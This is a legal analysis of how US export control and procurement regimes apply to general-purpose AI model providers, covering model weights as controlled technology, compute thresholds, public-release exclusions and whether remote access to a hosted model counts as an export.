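# Legal Classification of General-Purpose AI Model Providers under Defense and Dual-Use Regimes

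## How defense and dual-use law sorts products, transactions and companies

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering legal questions and producing images, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one. A company that develops such a model and offers it to others, as a download or as a service, is a provider. Providers sell largely the same product to schools, banks, foreign firms and armed forces. Governments have long regulated products with military uses through arms export rules, controls on dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses), and military procurement rules. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with hardware, blueprints and ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear in several places how they apply to AI models.

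### What a provider hands over

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. They first feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its processing units. These strengths are numbers called weights, which together with the model's architecture make up the working model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who obtains the file of weights can copy it.

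Further training, or fine-tuning, adapts a finished model to a purpose such as reading radiological images. It needs far less data than the original training. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model produced. Developers also add other software to the model to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing to the model GPT-5. Filters that block harmful prompts or answers are part of this added software, so a person who receives only the model's weights does not receive the filters.

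A provider can supply a model to others in three forms. One is the weights themselves, which the provider can give to a single customer under contract or let anyone download, in which case the model is called open-weight. The recipient then runs the model on their own machines and can retrain it, and the provider cannot take it back.

With remote access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt over a network and receives an output. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The provider can filter and log prompts and outputs, and can close the user's account.

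A customised version is a model that the provider has fine-tuned for a particular customer or built into that customer's software. The provider can deliver it as a file or as a service, so it raises the same questions about delivery as any other model. It also raises the question of whether the changes have made it a different product.

### The main US regimes

Two sets of US export rules matter most. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act. The ITAR govern defense articles, which are the items and technical data on the US Munitions List, and defense services, which include helping foreign persons design, make or use those articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover dual-use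 items, as well as ordinary civilian goods and some military items that the ITAR used to cover. Each entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

Other agencies hold narrower powers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions against particular countries and persons. These can cover services as well as goods, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, its Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services. A table of export regimes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) also lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Energy Department's controls on assistance to foreign nuclear activities, and the industrial security programme for defense contractors. Procurement law governs who may sell to the government and on what terms. For AI providers, the most important agency using it is the Department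 of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.

### Items, transactions, recipients and suppliers

These regimes classify four different objects, and a single sale can involve all of them.

A control list classifies items by what they are and what they can do. The first entries of *The United States Munitions List*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), cover firearms that use caseless ammunition and fully automatic firearms up to .50 caliber, whoever makes them. When a product's status is in doubt, the State Department looks at its form, function and performance. Whether the buyer intends a military or civilian use is not by itself a factor, according to the Department of State's *Purpose and Definitions*, the first part of the ITAR.

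AI makes it harder to say what the item is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes US controls arriving in stages, on chips, then weights, then models, each of which is a different item to list. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996, according to a footnote in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

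Other rules classify transactions. Under *General Prohibitions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a person may deal in an item under the EAR without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. Whether they do depends on the destination, recipient and purpose as well as the item. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. BIS can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that a specified transaction now needs a licence. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, received one in June 2026 covering foreign access to two models, and the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

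A third group of rules applies to named recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* (2020) sets out foreign companies, institutions and individuals by country, with a licence requirement and a policy for reviewing applications for each. A denial order is harsher because it withdraws a person's export privileges and can forbid others to deal with that person, even within one country.

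Suppliers acquire a legal status in several ways. Under the Department of State's *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*, a company that makes or exports a defense article in the United States even once must register with the department. Manufacturers must register even if they never export. A new registrant pays $3,000 a year but gets no export rights, because the main purpose of registration is to inform the government about who is in the business. Some activities, such as running a private imaging satellite, require an operating licence. An agency can also exclude a vendor, as the Department of War did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company has challenged in court.

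A supplier's status under one regime can affect its treatment under another. The Department of State treats a person who is ineligible to contract with a US government agency as generally ineligible for activities under the ITAR. A procurement exclusion could therefore obstruct a supplier's exports if its terms make the supplier ineligible to contract with an agency.

Still, most of the rules attach to items and transactions. Of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, three apply to certain items, or to foreign goods derived from US items or technology, under further conditions such as the destination. Others cover prohibited end users and end uses, embargoed countries, transit through certain states, and support by US persons for weapons proliferation or foreign military intelligence. The rest cover denial orders, breaches of licence terms, and dealing in goods one knows are tied to a violation.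 None applies to a company merely because it develops AI. Even ITAR registration depends on what a company has made or done.

Classifying a provider usually means classifying its conduct, one transaction at a time. The same company can have no obligations for one sale and need a licence for the next. The exceptions are rules that name a specific company, which need separate treatment because the company cannot avoid them by changing its product.

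### The order in which an exporter consults the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* starts with the munitions list. If any entry there describes the item, including a catch-all entry, the item is a defense article and the exporter need not check the Commerce list. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a ruling on whether the munitions list covers the product. The department must give a preliminary response within ten working days. If it has given no final answer after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster handling.

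If the munitions list does not cover an item, the exporter determines whether the EAR apply before consulting the dual-use list. They do not apply if another agency has exclusive jurisdiction over the item. Technology and software already available to the public also fall outside the EAR, with a few exceptions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, although US persons must still observe the ban on supporting weapons proliferation. A provider that publishes weights therefore has to determine whether they count as publicly available before it looks for an ECCN.

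The exporter checks any item still within the EAR against the Commerce Control List, starting with the entries for former ITAR items. An item that fits no entry is EAR99, a residual class. For a listed item, the ECCN gives the reasons for control. Gravity meters, for example, are controlled under ECCN 6A007 for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. A country chart then shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination, although a licence exception may remove the requirement.

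End-use and end-user rules come last. They apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so an unlisted item can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it.

Exporters classify their own items. They can ask BIS for a classification, which it must then provide, but they do not have to. A company that misclassifies an item still needs any licence the law requires. A provider can therefore sell a model for months based on its own reading of the rules before any official considers how the model should be classified.

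### One invented provider and four transactions

Larkfield AI is an invented company in California. It has trained a general-purpose model that writes software, finds flaws in existing software and answers scientific questions, and it did not design the model for military use. Its business includes four transactions:

- Larkfield sells remote access to a shipping company in Singapore. The customer's staff send prompts to servers in Oregon and receive answers, and the weights never leave those servers.
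- Larkfield employs an engineer in San Francisco, an Indian citizen on a work visa, who tests the model for dangerous capabilities. She can open and copy the weights.
- Larkfield posts the weights of a smaller model on a public website, where anyone in any country may download them free of charge.
- Larkfield fine-tunes its main model for the defense ministry of a NATO ally. It trains the model on the ministry's documents so that staff can use it to plan supplies and analyse intelligence, and it installs the weights on the ministry's closed network.

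Foreign persons receive something different in each case. The shipping company gets only answers. The engineer has the weights, though nothing has left California. The public release sends weights abroad to people Larkfield cannot identify, so it has no end user to screen. The ministry is a known customer with a declared military purpose, and Larkfield has altered the product to suit it, so the sale raises the questions of how the altered product is classified and whether Larkfield is supplying a defense service.

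### What is at stake for safety

A safety obligation is a legal duty to test a model, secure its weights, report incidents, screen users, publish safety information or limit dangerous uses. Some jurisdictions impose such duties through AI safety statutes. Export and procurement law can affect safety indirectly, because it helps determine who may have a model and in what form. The form determines how closely anyone can supervise the model's use.

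The models need supervision because of the same breadth that makes them useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a system that writes working code also helps people write malware. It adds that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Larkfield's public release would put the model beyond any safeguard that runs on the company's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that open-weight models spread across borders, permit misuse that nobody can monitor and are hard for a single developer to control. It also puts advanced open models only several months behind the leading closed ones, which suggests that blocking one release may delay access only briefly if comparable models appear elsewhere. Yet it credits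 open models with decentralising power and enabling safety research.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to models without other forms of governance moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Its evidence includes the spread of compressed copies of models and users switching to services in other countries. This evidence concerns where demand goes, not how much harm follows. The US Commerce Department weighed the benefits and risks of open weights in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including the time lag between closed and open models.

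Larkfield loses a safety tester if the law bars the engineer from the weights, but admitting her without conditions means one more person can copy the file. Larkfield can check the shipping company's prompts for misuse on the servers they pass through, but it cannot do this on the ministry's closed network. Any limit on the ministry's use therefore has to come from the contract, the ministry's own controls or the model's training.

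## Model weights as a controlled dual-use item

The EAR apply to "items", which include commodities, software and technology. An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin and is now abroad, or if a foreign producer made it with enough controlled US content or with certain US technology or equipment. Larkfield's weights would meet the first test on the servers in Oregon and the second on the ministry's network abroad. Both tests apply only if a file of weights is an item, and the general definitions leave it unclear which of the three kinds it would be.

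### Software, technology or neither

The EAR define software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, or that can be converted into a form it can carry out. A weights file contains numbers, not instructions, and separate code uses those numbers to compute an answer from a prompt. A provider that delivers both the code and the weights has clearly delivered software. It is doubtful whether the weights alone qualify, although the code does nothing useful without them.

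Technology is defined as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Model weights are information necessary to operate the model, so they fit the definition if the model counts as an item. The fit is still awkward because weights, unlike blueprints and manuals, don't teach a person who reads them how to make or run something.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, called AI models "software programs" in its background section but listed their weights as technology. The classification matters for Larkfield's engineer because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Letting her open the file is an export to India if weights are technology, but not if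 they are software in some form other than source code.

### What a listing adds

BIS assigned model weights the ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to D for software. The last three digits identify the entry, and technical notes define its terms.

An exporter can send an unlisted (EAR99) item to most customers without a licence, but still needs one for destinations such as Cuba and North Korea, for many companies on the Entity List, and for uses such as building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters must also keep records for five years. Larkfield would have to screen each customer before handing over a file, but would not have to test the model or protect the file after delivery.

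A model with no entry of its own might still fall under another entry. ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside commands. Larkfield's model finds flaws in software, so an official could argue that its weights are technology for developing intrusion software. But this reading would cover almost any model that can program well, which is a reason to doubt it. The entry also exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

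### The terms of ECCN 4E091

The entry covered the parameters (any values learned in training) of a model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule required exporters to get a licence to send such weights to any country. The stated reason for control was regional stability.

BIS would presume approval of applications for recipients headquartered in 18 foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and presume denial for those headquartered anywhere else. It justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, so their further spread would be difficult to stop after a single diversion. Several NATO members, including Poland and Portugal, were not among the 18, so BIS would have presumed denial if Larkfield's defense ministry were Polish.

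If the ministry had been Norwegian, Larkfield might not have needed a licence. The only exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered recipients headquartered in the favoured destinations. They could store the weights there or in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The storage site also had to meet security conditions. A separate provision waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the favoured destinations, so Larkfield's engineer could probably have continued her work.

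BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained abroad using advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. A French developer could therefore have needed a US licence to send its own model to a customer in Brazil.

Two exclusions narrowed the entry. The first was for published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release, including independent safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also train a published model further without bringing it under the entry. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or a quarter of a training total defined in the notes, whichever was higher. (BIS's own explanation gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

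The second exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker model when a stronger one was free. The threshold was the number of training operations that the best published methods would need to match the leading open model on an aggregate of common benchmarks. If that number were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been outside the entry. Exporters could rely on official guidance or technical opinions for this comparison. If open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, many models would have come off the list within a year of being added.

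The storage conditions come closest to a safety obligation. A data centre holding the weights had to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. It had to vet staff, run an insider-threat programme, and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to leak the full weights within six months had to be narrow and well defined, such as a service for sending prompts. For a model with 10^12 weights stored at two bytes each, or two terabytes in total, that speed is about 127 kilobytes a second.

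Cloud companies that trained models for customers and then handed over the weights faced a different risk. BIS warned them that if the customer was headquartered outside the favoured destinations, there was a substantial risk of an unlicensed export, which the cloud company might be aiding. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this warning effectively restricted some cloud services for Chinese customers, and rescinding the rule appeared to reopen that gap in the controls.

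### How to count to 10^26

BIS explained the count with a single layer of a network containing N weights. Passing one piece of training data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards to correct the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a dataset of D pieces costs 6ND. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 10^12 weights and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

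6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the model would not be listed.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not. BIS also set a rule for models trained on another model's output. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose Larkfield trains a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses its unpublished output as most of the text for training a second model, which takes 3 × 10^25. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but the second model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so its weights would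 be listed.

### Where training compute misjudges capability

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training computation (compute) a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance rises with compute when the architecture is fixed, but architectures change. Some models with 10^12 weights use only a tenth of them on each token, which reduces the total in the example above to about 10^25 operations. Such a model can perform much better than a conventional model trained with the same compute.

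Better methods make training compute an even weaker proxy for capability. BIS observed that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. A new model can therefore match one above the threshold while staying below it. BIS specified that the operation count used to exclude weaker models should not fall as algorithms improved, which gave exporters certainty but did not address newer, more efficient models. The rule on machine-written data also had a gap, because fine-tuning can require only about a thousand examples, which would account for far less than a tenth of training.

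The count also excluded computation done after training, although many current models improve their answers by working longer on each question. Two models with the same training total could therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user with many chips.

Specialised models are harder to cover with a compute threshold, because they can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. BIS cited a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. ECCN 4E091 had no lower threshold for them. It could also cover harmless models, since a developer can use 10^26 operations on poor data or remove dangerous material from the training set without changing the count. BIS committed to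 considering better measures as they became available.

### From listing to removal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the new administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. It objected that the rule would burden US companies, stifle innovation, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It made these objections to the controls on chips and weights together, and gave no separate reason for abandoning the entry on weights.

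The entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. On 12 May 2026, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule remained legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its enforcement discretion while it began to repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

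The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres. BIS stated there that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms the removal, although some of the chip provisions survive. Closed weights that fit no other entry are now EAR99 if they count as items at all. BIS can still require a licence by writing to the company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

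### What could replace the entry

The quickest purpose-built replacement is a temporary listing in the 0Y521 series. BIS created the series in 2012 for items that have no existing entry but give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for the product letter, so weights would be listed as 0E521 if treated as technology or 0D521 if treated as software. Commerce needs the agreement of the Departments of State and War to list an item. Once it is listed, exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials review applications case by case.

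A 0Y521 listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed the same control to a multilateral export control group. Any later extension requires a senior Commerce official to find that it serves national security or foreign policy. In January 2020, BIS used the series for software with one recognisable function, training neural networks to analyse geospatial images. A listing for general-purpose weights would need some way to separate the models that warrant control from the rest.

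Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code sets out a slower procedure for emerging and foundational technologies. The president must run a continuing process among Commerce, State, Energy, the Department of War and other agencies to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advisory committees. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include public notice and a comment period.

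Commerce then chooses the controls, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must propose the control to the relevant multilateral group within the following year. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the agencies decide whether national security justifies keeping it as a US control. A listing under section 4817 also makes the technology "critical" for foreign investment review, so a provider could face closer scrutiny of its investors as well as its customers.

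BIS began asking the public about AI under the section 4817 procedure in November 2018, but it did not use that procedure for the Diffusion Rule. It relied instead on its general power to list items and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts its rules from the usual requirement of advance notice and comment. It invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. BIS could list weights the same way again, so section 4817's questions about foreign availability and effectiveness protect providers only when BIS chooses to use that section's procedure.

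### Whether public release takes weights outside the EAR

None of these routes would by itself cover Larkfield's public release. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it is public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". *Publicly Available*, a guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, lists posting on public websites as a way to publish. The exclusion for open-weight models in ECCN 4E091 mostly restated this rule, so published weights would have been outside the entry even without the exclusion.

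Under older BIS guidance on research papers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. The same reasoning would apply to weights, so Larkfield would not need a licence for the first transfer abroad, even though the weights are not yet public when the upload starts. This reasoning would not protect a provider that gave a foreign partner a private copy with no intention of publishing it.

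Many providers release weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and these terms add doubt about whether the exclusion applies. A ban on using a model for surveillance probably leaves the exclusion intact, because anyone may still pass the file on. But a ban on sharing the file with unvetted users restricts dissemination, so if Larkfield added such a term as a safety measure, the term could bring the weights back under the EAR.

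The exclusion also covers only what the provider has published. If Larkfield describes unpublished training methods in answering a foreign developer's question about the model, that answer is a separate release of technology.

BIS can narrow the exclusion by regulation and has done so twice. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* notes the exception for certain encryption software. Disputes over encryption controls also led to court rulings on code as speech. The other exception is for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Weights resemble those files in that the recipient can use them without understanding them. However, a rule against publishing weights would affect far more research and commerce than the rule on gun files.

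### The case for listing weights, and the case against

The argument for a new entry starts with the difficulty a foreign buyer would have in producing the weights. Model architectures and supporting code are often public, but training a set of weights takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States already restricts sales of those chips to China. Without an entry for weights, a US provider can send trained weights to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, unless it knows of a prohibited use or user or BIS has told it that a licence is required. A buyer who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily than a remote user can, and a licence requirement lets officials check the buyer before that happens. The 2025 entry put no new restriction on remote access, so foreign customers could still have used the models.

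Providers already have good commercial reasons to guard their weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security assessed that developers held their most advanced weights closely. This makes reckless sales less likely, but a provider in financial trouble might accept a deal that a more financially stable one would refuse, and current rules would often allow it.

Theft is a more serious objection, because a licence requirement does not stop thieves. BIS tried to address it through the storage conditions, which would have made theft harder at foreign sites but did not apply to weights that stayed in the United States. Larkfield could have stored the same model in Oregon under weaker protection, and ECCN 4E091 would not have restricted this.

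Opponents can also object to the 2025 rule's exemption for open models. Larkfield could have posted a model above the threshold for anyone to download, yet it would have needed a licence to sell the same file to a Polish ministry. BIS could reply that no open model had reached the threshold and that it would watch for new risks. That reply was reasonable in January 2025, but it becomes weaker as open models improve. Each strong open release also removes some closed models from control.

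Listing models by tested capability would avoid some of the faults of a compute threshold, because officials could assess how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whatever its size. But someone would have to test the model before the exporter could classify it, and a poor test could miss abilities that a determined user would find. Compute is easier to verify, and a developer knows it before training begins. A workable entry might use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which need a licence.

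The case for listing is strongest for the weights of closed models with demonstrated dangerous abilities that no open model matches, when the provider intends to transfer the file. The diplomatic objection from 2025 would be weaker against such an entry if the entry treated more allies as trusted recipients. Listing would delay the spread of these abilities, which is worthwhile if governments and software makers use the time to prepare defences.

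## Whether remote access to a model is an export

Most of a provider's foreign customers never receive a file of weights. Larkfield's customer in Singapore gets only answers, so a licence requirement for transferring weights does not affect that sale. Apart from a rule against helping weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, the EAR apply to the sale only if answering a prompt is an export. For years, official advice to cloud companies indicated that it was not. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order based on the opposite view, then withdrew it before any court had ruled on the question.

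### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out which items and activities the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The release is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

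Deemed exports do not include object code, so a company in California can give an Indian employee there a compiled program without exporting anything. If the company emails her the same program while she is in India, that is an export, because exports across the border can involve any item, including object code. The rules probably differ because source code shows a reader how a program works, whereas object code mainly lets the recipient run it.

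"Release" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A foreign person's inspection of an item is a release if it reveals technology or source code. An oral or written exchange of technology or source code is also a release, whether in the United States or abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised these definitions in 2016, partly to match terms in the ITAR. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and took the same view of potential access because it reveals nothing. On that reasoning, a visitor who walks past a machine and learns nothing about its design has not received technology, nor has an employee who could open a folder but never does.

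Under Part 734, a company can send or store unclassified technology abroad without exporting it if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Giving a foreign person access only to the encrypted form is not a release. But anyone who hands over a password knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as they would to hand over the technology itself.

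Under these definitions, opening the weights is a release to Larkfield's engineer if weights are technology, whereas the shipping company's staff inspect only answers.

### Official advice on cloud services

BIS addressed remote computing in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown summarises the agency's position as being that remote access to cloud software is not an export of any kind if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The industry relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. The reasoning is that the EAR govern items, while a customer who uses a program on someone else's computer receives a service.

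BIS can revise its advice, as it did in part in May 2025. The opinions also predate general-purpose models. Much of the hosted software of 2014 did a fixed job, such as keeping accounts, and returned little technical information that the customer had not put in. A model's answer can contain technical information that is new to the customer. The government could reasonably argue that the older advice does not settle whether such an answer transfers technology.

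### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June 2026. The company had held Mythos back from wide release after warning about its hacking capabilities. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

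On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and for releasing either model to a foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The administration issued it because of a reported weakness in safeguards, which the administration considered grave and Anthropic considered minor.

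Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the government. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models (including open-weight ones) had similar capabilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers.

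The customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. It had employees in Canada and had built its own product on Fable 5, which it used under contract. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the court to vacate the order. The complaint argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

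Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

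Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke a commitment. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal.

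Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Other departments review licence applications, he said, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. He said that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, carried out such assessments. He added that companies that did not follow the June executive order's voluntary pre-release process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

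Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped its suit after access was restored. No court decided whether the original order was lawful, and the withdrawal was not an admission that it was unlawful.

### Whether the model is technology

The government's order was valid as applied to ordinary users only if the model is an item under the EAR, access to it is an export or another regulated transfer, and some legal power supports a worldwide licence requirement.

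Commerce did not need a control-list entry for the models, because an is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR. The letter therefore did not depend on ECCN 4E091, which BIS was not enforcing. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the actual item of technology. He wrote before the letter became public and found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face.

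The letter named the models themselves, however, not their weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code. The letter also did not identify the item for which the models were necessary information. If the government says the item is the model itself, the model would be both the item and the technology for using it.

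Treating the model as software would avoid that difficulty, but the order could then cover foreign users in the United States only if the software was source code.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. This defence looks weak because the exclusion requires the item itself to be public. Anyone could open an account for Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could freely obtain and pass on the weights. The government's first premise is therefore fairly strong for weights, but calling the whole service a "model" does not make every use of it a transfer of those weights.

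### Whether access releases the model

For a user abroad, the government would have to show a transmission out of the United States. The model's answers cross the border, but its weights do not. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. For a foreign user inside the United States, nothing has to cross the border, so the order depends entirely on whether access is a release.

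The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, that access is probably a release of technology. An employee who uses only the chat interface is in the same position as a customer.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract what the weights contain, which is the strongest practical argument for treating access as a transfer. In distillation, a group sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. A rival that can reproduce much of a model's performance has gained something close to what an export control on weights is meant to deny it.

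The argument is less convincing as a reading of the current regulations. Someone with enough skill and time can reconstruct source code from object code, yet transferring object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. Harvard Law Review infers that the possibility of distillation should not make model access a release either. The comparison is stronger for foreign users in the United States than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But an overseas customer of Anthropic does not receive the model's object code, and distillation produces a new model with different weights.

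Distillation also takes far more queries than ordinary use. Controls on accounts that send suspicious volumes of prompts would address distillation more directly than a ban broad enough to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question. The government might still prefer the broader ban if it believed that a foreign laboratory could spread its queries across many accounts.

The government could also compare an Anthropic login to a software key, which under the EAR needs the same authorisation as the software it lets a customer use. It would then not have to show that a user sees the weights. But a login to a hosted service is different from a key for software that the customer runs. If every login were a software key, many cloud subscriptions would need licences, contrary to the advisory opinions. Commerce did not cite this rule as a ground for the letter.

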